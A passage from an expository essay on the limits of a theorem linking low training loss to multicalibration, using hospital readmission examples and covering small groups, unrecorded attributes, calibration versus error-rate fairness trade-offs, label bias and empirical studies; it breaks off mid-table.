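That has changed as developers have run short of good text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a shift from single-pass training to reusing data. The developers of the open model OLMo 3 limit repetition to between four and seven passes, and Phi-4's developers reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text.

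Repeating training text a few times may do little harm to the argument. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained language models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on fresh and repeated text, and compared their loss on held-out text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as the same amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated text fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes when the training run was short for the model's size, and after about ten when it was long. With heavy repetition, some models ended with a higher loss than after a single pass. The study did not measure calibration, but it did measure loss on new cases, which the theorem requires to be low.

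Larger networks make the theorem's count of exceptional sizes less worrying, but they overfit sooner on a fixed dataset, so a team with limited data cannot simply choose a larger one. In the same experiments, when the amount of distinct text was fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A hospital that trains for dozens of passes over the same records is far from the single-pass setting.

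### Nobody knows which k applies

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that the theorem is not constructive, so a team cannot use it to work out which groups its own network covers. It establishes that low loss gives multicalibration for some class of smaller networks, but provides no way to determine how large those networks can be. Błasiok and colleagues also acknowledge that they offer no guidance on choosing k.

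With a tolerance of 0.05 and k = 1,000, at most 400,800 network sizes are exceptional, so a network with one million nodes may or may not have an exceptional size. For k = 2,500 the limit is 1,000,800, so every size up to one million could be exceptional. The exceptional sizes also depend on the population, so a size that works for one hospital's patients may fail for another's.

The version with a size penalty gives a better guarantee in theory. If the penalty is 1/N per node and the search finds the true minimum, the tolerance is √((k + 2)/N) for every k at once. With N = 400,800, that is about 0.005 for k = 10, 0.05 for k = 1,000 and 0.16 for k = 10,000, so the guarantee weakens gradually as groups become harder to compute. But it requires an exact search over networks of every size, which no training method performs.

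Even if a team knew k, it could not tell whether a 1,000-node network can pick out the patients the team cares about, because that depends on the features. The tolerance is also weaker for small groups, as the next section explains.

### The training loss may not be proper

Błasiok and colleagues extend the theorem from squared loss to cross-entropy and other proper losses that meet mild conditions. For cross-entropy, the tolerance is √((α + ε)/2), with at most 0.69(k + 1)/α exceptional sizes. With k = 1,000 and ε = 0, a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.005 and at most about 139,000 exceptional sizes, roughly a third of the number for squared loss.

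The objection is stronger when a team changes the loss. Suppose few patients return, and the hospital counts each return five times in training to give returns more influence on the model. For a patient whose true risk is 0.2, the prediction that minimises the weighted loss is then 5 × 0.2/(5 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 0.56. The model would be calibrated for an imaginary population with five times as many returns, and would overstate the risk of real patients in every group.

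Language models often go through a later stage of training that does not use a proper loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model: the original, one trained further on example answers with cross-entropy, and one that had also been trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, using direct preference optimisation. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. A low cross-entropy at an early stage therefore does not guarantee that the finished model is well calibrated.

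### The population can change after training

The theorem assumes that the model is trained and used on the same population. In the most favourable kind of change, the mix of patients differs but the risk for any given set of features stays the same. Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that multicalibration can then carry over if the change in the mix is close to a function in the audited class.

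Suppose over-75s make up 20% of patients at the first hospital and 40% at an otherwise similar second hospital. To get the average error at the second hospital, we count each over-75 at the first hospital twice and everyone else 0.75 times. Dividing these weights by 2 gives an auditor function that depends only on age, with values of 1 for over-75s and 0.375 for everyone else. If the model is multicalibrated for that function with a tolerance of 0.05, its average error at the second hospital is at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10. To also protect a particular group there, the auditor class must include the product of the age weights and the function for that group.

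This protection disappears when the risk changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that a model calibrated in every group during training can become miscalibrated across groups in use if an outcome becomes more common in one group, even when the features of people with and without the outcome stay the same. Suppose the return rate in one group rises from 40% to 60%. The odds of returning are then 2.25 times as high at every score, so patients with a score of 0.20 return 36% of the time and those with a score of 0.60 return 77% of the time. In a group whose return rate has not changed, the same scores remain correct.

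Changes in hospital practice can have a similar effect. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* describes a model that predicts long hospital stays after aortic surgery. Its calibration was almost perfect in the internal cohort. At a second hospital it ranked patients about as well but consistently underestimated their risk, with the odds of a long stay roughly five times as high as predicted. The researchers suggest differences in care, discharge policies and referrals as likely causes. The reported figures cover all patients together, so they don't show whether the predictions were worse for some groups than others. A team moving a model to a new hospital needs labelled cases from that hospital to find out, however low the loss was at the old one.

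## Groups that are too small or that the features cannot identify

Suppose the theorem's premises all hold, and the hospital's network is multicalibrated with a tolerance of 0.05 for every group that a 1,000-node network can compute. The guarantee can still be useless for some patients, because their group is very small or can't be identified from the hospital's records.

### What the tolerance means for a small group

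The tolerance γ limits a group's average error only after the formula multiplies it by p, the group's share of the population. Multicalibration therefore guarantees only that

|average error in the group| ≤ γ/p

With γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.10 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.25 for one that makes up a fifth. It is 1 for a 5% group and 5 for a 1% group. Limits this large rule nothing out, because a probability cannot be off by more than 1.

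To limit the average error to 0.05 for a group that makes up 1% of the population, the tolerance must be 0.0005. Even with perfect training, this requires an α of 0.00000025, and for k = 1,000 the theorem then allows about 4 billion exceptional network sizes.

A small change to the proof improves these figures. Instead of the lemma's small step βc, we can add the group's whole average error e to its members' scores. This needs no more nodes and lowers the loss by at least pe². Unless the network's size is exceptional, pe² is therefore at most α + ε, which gives

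|e| ≤ √((α + ε)/p)

The table compares the two bounds. The middle columns assume α + ε = 0.0025, which corresponds to γ = 0.05. The last two columns show how many exceptional sizes each bound allows for k = 1,000 if the average error within the group must be at most 0.05.

| Group's share | Limit from γ/p | Limit from larger step | Exceptional sizes, γ/p | Exceptional sizes, larger step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
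| 50% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.11 | 10 million | 2 million |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 160 million | 8 million |
| 1% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 4 billion | 40 million |

The better bound still permits an average error of 0.50 in a group that makes up 1% of the population. Lowering that limit to 0.05 requires a loss within 0.000025 of the lowest possible, and no team could confirm that its network was that close.

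### Little to gain from correcting a small group

Correcting a miscalibrated group lowers the loss that training minimises, but only slightly if the group is small. Removing an error of 0.1 for 1% of patients lowers the average squared loss by 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001. Removing the same error for half the patients would lower it by 0.005, fifty times as much.

The size penalty quantifies this trade-off. In the earlier example, each node had to lower the loss by about 0.0000025, so a reduction of 0.0001 justifies about 40 nodes. If identifying the group and correcting its scores takes more than that, the search will leave the error in place, unless the extra nodes also improve other predictions.

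A team choosing between finished models can miss the gain too. Suppose the hospital compares a model with a corrected version on the same 10,000 held-out patients. The versions differ only in their scores for the 100 patients in a small group, which are 0.3 in the original and 0.4 in the corrected version. The true return rate for this group is 40%. If fewer than 35 of the 100 return, the original has the lower test loss, and this happens about one time in eight. Two separately trained models would also score the other 9,900 patients differently, and the effect on the loss could easily outweigh the expected gain of 0.0001.

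### Why the definition weights groups by size

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, weight groups the same way when they test yes-or-no decisions for fairness. They multiply each group's disparity by the group's share of the population and require the product to stay below a threshold. They acknowledge that this lets a team ignore very small groups, but argue that this is unavoidable when disparities are estimated from a sample. In a sample of 10,000 patients, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population has about 10 members. If its true return rate is 40%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, so a team can hardly tell from the data that a score of 0.25 is wrong.

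In slides on intersectional fairness, Foulds (2019) objects that this approach "punts on small groups" so that its guarantees will carry over from a sample to new data. This is accurate, and equally true of multicalibration, but changing the weights would not supply the data that small groups lack.

The amount of data needed can be very large. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, learning a predictor with a size-weighted calibration error of at most γ in every group takes about 1/γ³ labelled cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Plain calibration takes about 1/γ². Using 1/γ³, a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to 8,000 cases. Limiting the unweighted error to 0.05 in a group that makes up 1% of the population requires a γ of 0.0005, which corresponds to 8 billion cases.

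The worst case involves a list of groups that grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a short, fixed list, about 1/γ² cases are enough, according to the same paper. Checking one group's average score requires even fewer cases. About 400 members give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and a 1% group would have that many members among 40,000 of the hospital's patients.

A team that wants to cover many kinds of group at once needs more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies classes of groups too large to list, such as all small decision trees over patients' features. An algorithm that explores such a class only by fitting its members to data can succeed with about d/γ³ cases, where d is the class's VC dimension, a standard measure of its richness. When d is at least about 1/γ, no efficient algorithm of this kind can do much better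 in the worst case.

### A large group that the features do not reveal

Suppose half of the hospital's patients live alone, but the hospital doesn't record this. Suppose also that, for every possible record, 60% of patients who live alone return, compared with 20% of the others, and that the recorded features don't help tell the two groups apart. Then any given record has an even chance of belonging to someone who lives alone, and the true probability of return given that record is 0.4.

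The best predictor the hospital can build therefore gives everyone a score of 0.4. Its squared loss is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, the lowest that any function of the features can reach. The predictor also passes every audit that uses only the features and the score. Among patients with any given record, 40% return, so E[c(y − f)] is 0 for every auditor function c. Yet the scores are 0.2 too low for patients who live alone and 0.2 too high for everyone else. If the hospital offers follow-up care to patients with scores above 0.5, no one receives it, although half the patients have a 60% risk of returning.

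A larger network, longer training or more records with the same features would not change this. In the three-part division of excess loss by Liu and colleagues, these measures reduce only the first two parts, which are already zero here. The third part is

E[Var(q(x, a) | x)]

where q(x, a) is the true probability given features x and group a. It is the average variance in true risk among people who have the same features but belong to different groups. In the example, the true risk for any record is 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. Recording who lives alone would lower the best possible loss by this amount, from 0.24 to 0.20. The average calibration gap can be at most the square root of the excess loss, and √0.04 is 0.2, so the hidden group is as badly miscalibrated as the bound allows.

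### Race and other attributes that are partly recoverable

Real features usually contain some information about group membership. Race, the example Błasiok and colleagues use in their warning, may be partly predictable without being "perfectly computable from existing features". *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) gives two common reasons why a dataset lacks information on sensitive groups: privacy rules restrict access to it, or nobody collected it because it seemed unnecessary.

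The table shows how much partial information helps. It gives the best possible scores when the example includes an added feature that correctly indicates whether someone lives alone for a given fraction of each group and is otherwise unrelated to risk.

| Feature is correct for | Score if it indicates "with others" | Score if it indicates "alone" | Average error in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
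| 70% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A feature that is right for 80% of patients removes only about a third of the error. In every row, the model still has the lowest loss that its features permit and passes every audit based on them. Protection for a racial group, for example, therefore depends on how accurately all the features together predict race, not just on whether race correlates with postcode or insurance status. It also depends on how much risk still differs by race among people with the same features.

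Bharti and colleagues prove a related bound for groups that a function of the features approximates. The size-weighted calibration error in the true group is at most the error in the approximate group plus the fraction of the population that the function misclassifies. If the tolerance for the approximate group is 0.05 and the function misclassifies 5% of patients, the bound is 0.10. For a true group that makes up 20% of patients, this allows a calibration error of up to 0.5 among its members.

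Small groups make the problem worse. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a function that places nobody in it is right for 99% of people. The approximate group is then empty, so it has no calibration error, but the bound on the error for actual members is 0.01/0.01 = 1. Bharti and colleagues conclude that no method can guarantee multicalibration for the true groups without data on who belongs to them, although good approximations can limit the possible error.

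### Intersections and fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for cases where a model appears fair to each broad group but is unfair to people in some combination of those groups. The name comes from drawing electoral districts to favour one party, but a model can be unfair in this way without anyone intending it. In their example, half the population is black and half white, half of each group are men, and a classifier gives positive decisions only to black men and white women. Men, women, black people and white people all receive positive decisions 50% of the time, but black women and white men never do.

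The example concerns decisions, but scores can have the same fault. For the hospital patients in the first section, return rates matched scores for each sex and each age band, but not for any combination of the two.

The theorem easily covers combinations of two attributes if both are among the features. For two yes-or-no features a and b, a single node can compute max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only for people who have both. But combining many attributes makes the groups small. Ten yes-or-no attributes create 1,024 combinations, so a hospital with 10,000 patients has about ten in each on average. If race is not recorded, the features can identify combinations of race and sex only as well as they identify race.

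Kearns and colleagues tested for this problem with census, policing and crime data on 1,994 US communities. They trained models to predict which communities had high rates of violent crime, then used an auditing algorithm to search for groups whose false alarm rate differed from the overall rate. The groups were defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes, mostly racial statistics. The models ranged from an error rate of about 0.12 with a size-weighted disparity of 0.025 to an error rate of about 0.21 with no disparity. If a group's low-crime communities make up 10% of all communities, a disparity of 0.025 means that the group's false alarm rate differs from the overall rate by 25 percentage points. The researchers measured these disparities on their training data, so the disparities could be different in new communities.

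*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that a later study by Kearns and co-authors found that several common methods for making models fair often satisfied their constraints for single attributes but left substantial disparities for combinations of attributes. A hospital that checks sex and race separately could therefore miss a serious problem even after trying to make its model fair.

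### Do rich features solve the problem?

One reply is that modern datasets contain enough features to identify most groups of interest in practice. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained logistic regression on census data for 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group attribute made the scores only slightly less calibrated by gender and race, and the groups' 95% confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. The scores were also nearly calibrated for combinations of race and gender.

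This evidence is weaker for other groups and datasets. The census data include a field with values such as "husband" and "wife", so removing the gender column hides little information about gender. Overlapping intervals are also a lenient test for small groups, because small groups have wide intervals. A fifth of this dataset is about 9,800 people, so a group with a 3% share would have about 30 people in each tenth of the score range. The interval around an observed rate of 50% would then extend about 18 percentage points either way.

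A better version of the reply doesn't require the features to identify the group. The last part of the excess loss is also zero if group membership makes no difference to risk once the features are known. Suppose patients who live alone return more often only because they miss doses of their medicine, and the hospital records missed doses. A good model can then be calibrated for patients who live alone even if it can't tell who they are. Adding features that explain why risk differs may therefore help groups that nobody thought to list.

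But a hospital cannot tell from its features and outcomes alone whether this has happened. In the example where everyone has a score of 0.4, the records would look the same whether there were two equal-sized groups with risks of 20% and 60% or every patient had a 40% risk. To tell which is true, the hospital has to find out who lives alone, at least for a sample of patients. Richer features also don't add patients to a small group, and they make it possible to define many more small groups. The reply is therefore most convincing for large groups that many features help to predict, and least convincing for small intersections that involve an unrecorded attribute.

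## Fairness questions that calibration does not answer

Suppose the hospital's model is multicalibrated with a tolerance of zero for every group in its auditor class. Patients could still object that the model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, that its scores ignore useful information, or that the hospital is predicting the wrong outcome.

### Equal calibration, unequal mistakes

Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.2 and 0.8, to two new groups of 1,000 patients each. In both groups, 20% of patients with the lower score return and 80% of those with the higher score do. Half of group A has the higher score, but only a quarter of group B does. The hospital offers follow-up care to everyone with a score above 0.5.

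| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 400 of 500 return | 200 of 250 return |
| Score of 0.2 | 100 of 500 return | 150 of 750 return |
| Overall return rate | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 650 (8%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 350 (43%) |

The false positive rate is the share of non-returning patients whose score is above the threshold. The false negative rate is the share of returning patients whose score is below it. Group B has the stronger complaint here, because 43% of its returning patients get no follow-up care, compared with 20% in group A. If the scores instead predicted reoffending and a court jailed everyone above 0.5, group A would have the stronger complaint.

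In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Defenders of the tool replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were true. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

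Chouldechova also showed how such a difference can affect sentences. If a court gives the maximum sentence to everyone above the threshold and the minimum to everyone else, the gap between the two groups' average sentences, among people who would not reoffend, is the difference in false positive rates times the sentencing range. With a range of 0 to 12 months and the rates in the table, these people would serve an average of 2.4 months in group A and 0.9 months in group B.

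### Why the criteria conflict

The unequal error rates follow from the different return rates. Let p be a group's return rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of patients above the threshold who return. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova showed that

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so the middle factor is 0.25. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for group A and 0.54 × 0.25 × 0.57 = 0.08 for group B. Two groups with the same PPV but different return rates cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in extreme cases such as a threshold that produces no false positives.

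The reoffending rates in the Broward data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. To give both groups the same false positive rate and the same positive predictive value (PPV), a tool would have had to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggested that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ, for example by using different thresholds for different groups.

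Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, whatever the threshold. It shows that calibration generally conflicts with separation, the criterion that scores be unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. Separation requires, at the least, that returning patients have the same average score in both groups, and that non-returning patients do too. Call these averages s₁ and s₀. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the return rate, so

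(1 − p)s₀ + p s₁ = p, or (1 − p)s₀ = p(1 − s₁)

If s₀ and s₁ are the same in both groups, then either both groups have the same p, or the model predicts every outcome perfectly (s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 1). Neither is true in the example, and the averages differ: s₀ is 0.32 in group A and 0.25 in group B, while s₁ is 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B.

Equal return rates make separation possible but do not guarantee it. Giving every patient the common rate as their score would achieve it, but that score would be useless for deciding whom to help. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the return rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also applies to human judgements, so replacing the model with a panel of doctors would not avoid the conflict.

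Independence, which requires scores to have the same distribution in every group, conflicts with calibration even more directly. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its return rate, so groups with different return rates must have different average scores.

### What lower loss does to the other criteria

These results say that a perfectly calibrated model must usually violate separation. Liu and colleagues extended the conclusion to models that are only close to the best possible predictor. For squared loss, they proved that

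separation gap ≥ C × Q − 2√(excess loss)

- The separation gap compares the average score of people with a given outcome in one group with the average for everyone with that outcome. It is the mean size of this difference over the population.
- Q is the average difference between a group's rate of the outcome and the overall rate.
- C is the fraction of the variance in outcomes that remains once we know the features and the group.

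In the example, the overall return rate is 42.5%, so Q is 0.075. Suppose the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 are the true risks, which makes the excess loss zero. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 out of a total of 0.244, so C is about 0.65. The bound is therefore 0.049, which equals the model's actual separation gap. Further training can't remove this gap without making the predictions worse.

As excess loss falls, the lower bound on the separation gap rises towards C × Q. But like the calibration bound, it is weak unless excess loss is very small. In the example, it exceeds zero only when excess loss is below 0.0006. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, training on more examples reduced both the loss and the differences in calibration between groups, but did not shrink the separation gap. They also proved a similar lower bound for independence, which approaches Q as excess loss falls.

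Unlike better training, better features reduce C. Suppose new features let the hospital replace the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.05 and 0.95, still calibrated in both groups. To match the return rates, half of group A and a third of group B must have the higher score. The false positive rates fall to 5% and 2.6%, the false negative rates to 5% and 9.5%, and the separation gap to 0.015. The independence gap stays at 0.075 because the average scores are still 0.50 and 0.35. A team that cares about error rates therefore has reason to look for better features, but no features can make calibrated scores independent of group when return rates differ.

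Liu and colleagues concluded that calibration is an appropriate fairness criterion only where we would expect ordinary training, given enough data, to be fair. Whether we should expect this depends partly on whether unequal error rates are unfair.

### The case against equal error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that decision-makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, based on the harms and benefits of acting. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%. Groups with different distributions of risk will then usually have different error rates, even if the court makes the best possible decision about each person. Error rates are a poor test of whether each group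 faces the same standard, because they average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Equalising error rates can do harm, as an example from diabetes screening shows. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from US survey data on 18,000 people. They assumed, following earlier research, that screening is worth its cost and inconvenience when a patient's risk exceeds 1.5%. Using that threshold for everyone would miss 1.7% of white patients and less than 0.1% of Asian patients who have diabetes. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would make the false negative rate 0.7% in both groups. But the clinic would then screen some white patients for whom the cost and inconvenience outweigh the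 benefit, and turn away Asian patients with a risk of 2%, who would benefit.

A model can also equalise error rates by becoming less accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel took risk scores for violent reoffending in Broward County and gradually merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants, giving them all the average score. With a detention threshold of 25%, the false positive rate for black defendants fell until it matched that for white defendants. By then, the black defendants above the threshold were no longer the riskiest, and the scores ranked a random black reoffender above a random black non-reoffender only 57% of the time, compared with 76% originally and 50% for guessing.

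Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues prove in the expanded version of their paper (2023) that many formal fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative on every goal considered. In their college admissions example, following these criteria could produce a class both less diverse and less well prepared than the college could otherwise have admitted. They recommend comparing the consequences of different policies instead of requiring a model to pass a formal test. The philosophical article *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

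These arguments are strongest for decisions like diabetes screening, where the clinic can screen everyone who would benefit and patients bear most of the consequences of a mistake. They are weaker when places are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a $10,000 budget for rides to court, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximise attendance brought 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides went to Black residents. Raising their share to 50% reduced the gain to 710. When the researchers put a similar choice to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the policy that maximised attendance. Even accurate risk estimates cannot determine how much attendance to give up for a more equal distribution of rides.

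Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that their single threshold assumes a mistake does about the same harm whoever it affects, and they note that a policymaker might, for example, set a higher threshold for detaining single parents. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether calibration deserves its special status. He argues that people don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

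The diabetes case is a good reason not to equalise error rates automatically, but it doesn't show that a team can ignore who bears the mistakes, especially when the decision is a punishment. The argument for a single threshold also requires that the estimates are accurate and that they measure the right risk, and calibration doesn't guarantee either.

### Scores that ignore useful information

Calibrated scores can be much less accurate than the available data allow. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. Suppose black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in neighbourhoods with more defaults. If the bank scores people by postcode alone, its scores are calibrated by race, but it can use them to justify refusing nearly all black applicants. This resembles redlining,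 the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

In a hypothetical example, a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods, with default rates of 10% and 20%. It scores each applicant by their neighbourhood's default rate and lends only to those who score below 0.15, so it refuses everyone from the second neighbourhood. Half of those applicants have steady incomes and a default rate of only 5%, while the other half default 35% of the time. The bank has therefore refused 500 low-risk applicants, 475 of whom would have repaid, even though each neighbourhood's score matches its default rate for both black and white applicants.

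Multicalibration can expose this if the auditor functions use income. For a function that picks out people with steady incomes in the second neighbourhood, E[c(y − f)] is 0.25 × (0.05 − 0.20) = −0.0375. The model fails a test with zero tolerance, though it would pass with a tolerance of 0.05. But as with the patients who live alone, no audit can find the error if the bank never collects income data or hides it from the auditors. Auditors therefore need access to information that the developers left out of the model.

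Separating the two income groups would lower the average squared loss in the second neighbourhood by 0.15² = 0.0225, so ordinary training on all the data would favour a model that separates them. The discriminatory bank also loses money, because it refuses profitable customers. But a bank can make the same mistake without intending to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that inexperienced developers may leave out important predictors.

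Reporting risk in a few broad categories can also lead to unequal treatment. Suppose people in the "high risk" category reoffend 60% of the time in both groups, but the category starts at a risk of 40% for one group and 50% for the other. The category is calibrated, yet a court that detains everyone in it will detain someone with a 45% risk from the first group and release someone with the same risk from the second. To detect this, an auditor has to examine the cut-offs and underlying scores as well as the categories.

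### Calibration to the wrong outcome

Even a multicalibrated model that uses all the relevant features inherits any bias in the recorded outcome, which may be only a proxy for what the team cares about. Suppose 40% of patients in each of two groups become ill enough to need hospital care within a month. In the first group, 90% of these patients return to the hospital, but only 60% do in the second, because the rest go elsewhere or can't get there. The recorded return rates are therefore 36% and 24%. A model that predicts each group's rate for all its members is calibrated for recorded returns, but offering follow-up care only to patients with a predicted risk above 0.3 excludes the whole second group.

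The best-known real case is a commercial tool for choosing patients for extra care, which Obermeyer and co-authors studied in 2019. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that such programmes aim to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the tools often predict future spending instead. White patients were more likely to seek treatment, so they had higher costs than equally sick Black patients. As a result, Black patients were less likely to get extra care than white patients with the same needs.

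The tool predicted costs equally well for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. An audit for multicalibration with costs as the outcome could therefore have missed the racial bias, which appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. They calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures also cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

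*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not apply elsewhere. It adds that Obermeyer and co-authors later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. The same problem can arise with measures other than cost. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed someone with diabetes, using age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They compared its scores with a better measure that also counted blood tests, which the survey had offered to all participants. The model underestimated risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, who may have had less access to doctors. Including race as a feature did not prevent this, because the model had learned each group's rate of diagnosis rather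 than its rate of disease.

Crime data have a similar weakness. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people whose records show no new offence may therefore have committed one, and if police catch offenders from one group more often, risk scores calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's relative risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning, but they add that it varies with the outcome being predicted. Arrests for violent crime seem less racially biased than drug arrests, and failure to repay is the very event a lender wants to predict.

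The first remedy is to choose a better outcome. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its developers tried the checklist on models of hospital readmission. The researchers who examined racial bias in health care datasets developed a method for comparing possible outcomes using a small sample. They tested it on 1,024 patients, comparing total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions, and report that it could identify the least biased outcome.

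If a team can't get reliable labels for everyone, it can sometimes correct the audit instead. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, observe that existing multicalibration methods assume clean labels, and derive corrections for several kinds of incomplete ones. In one setting, a hospital has a sample of confirmed diabetes cases and a separate sample of patients whose status it doesn't know. If it knows the overall rate π of diabetes, it can use the identity

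E[c(y − f)] = π × (average of c among true cases) − (average of c × f among all patients)

Suppose 10% of all patients have diabetes, and a group that makes up 20% of patients accounts for 30% of confirmed cases. If the group's average score is 0.10, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01. Dividing by the group's share of patients gives 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, so the group's scores are five percentage points too low on average.

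The correction works only if the confirmed cases represent all true cases. If doctors miss more cases in this group, so that it accounts for only 20% of confirmed cases, the formula gives zero and the audit does not show the error. The correction can therefore fail in the same situation that makes a doctor's diagnosis a biased label. To detect the error, the hospital would have to test a random sample of patients from each group, whether or not they had seen a doctor.

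## What trained models show

Studies of calibration within groups in trained models have found mixed results. Networks trained on tabular data often had little error that a correction could remove, but a prize-winning skin cancer detector's scores had errors related to patients' age.

### Logistic regression on income and reoffending data

Liu and colleagues ran early experiments with logistic regression, not neural networks. Besides the census results by race and gender described earlier, they checked groups defined by age, education, type of employer and weekly working hours. The groups' confidence intervals overlapped in most or all tenths of the score range. For attributes with many categories, they plotted only the three largest, so the plots leave out the small groups for which their bound is weakest.

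Deliberately weakening the model, by removing features or limiting the weights more tightly, raised both the loss and the sufficiency gap. The sufficiency gap measures how much a person's group still reveals about the outcome once the score is known. These results fit the theory, but the gap only compares groups with each other, so it would be zero even if the scores were ten points too high for everyone.

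The second dataset covered 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the model used seven features to predict who would reoffend within two years. As on the census data, the sufficiency gap for race shrank with more training examples. The gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. This is hard to interpret because the test set had only about 1,440 people, or 180 in each of eight score ranges. Even if men and women with the same score reoffended at the same rate, chance alone would produce a measured gap of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

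### Networks before and after correction

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran a much larger test. They trained models on nine datasets, measured calibration error in roughly 10 to 20 groups per dataset, and tried to reduce the largest group error by post-processing. If ordinary training already gives multicalibration, post-processing should reduce that error only slightly.

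Five of the datasets were tables: 196,000 Californians' incomes, 45,000 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, 114,000 Texas mortgage applications, and 11,000 records from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which covers healthcare use in the US. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models of six kinds on these tables and ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times with different settings. For images and text, they used larger networks, with up to about 90 million parameters, and ran about 1,700 corrections.

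The table shows the results for all the neural networks. It uses a smoothed version of calibration error, which avoids sorting scores into fixed ranges. The researchers tried two multicalibration algorithms, the original from Hebert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family, and the last column gives the better of the two results.

| Data | Network | Overall error | Worst group | Worst group after correction |
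|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Small network | 0.012 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
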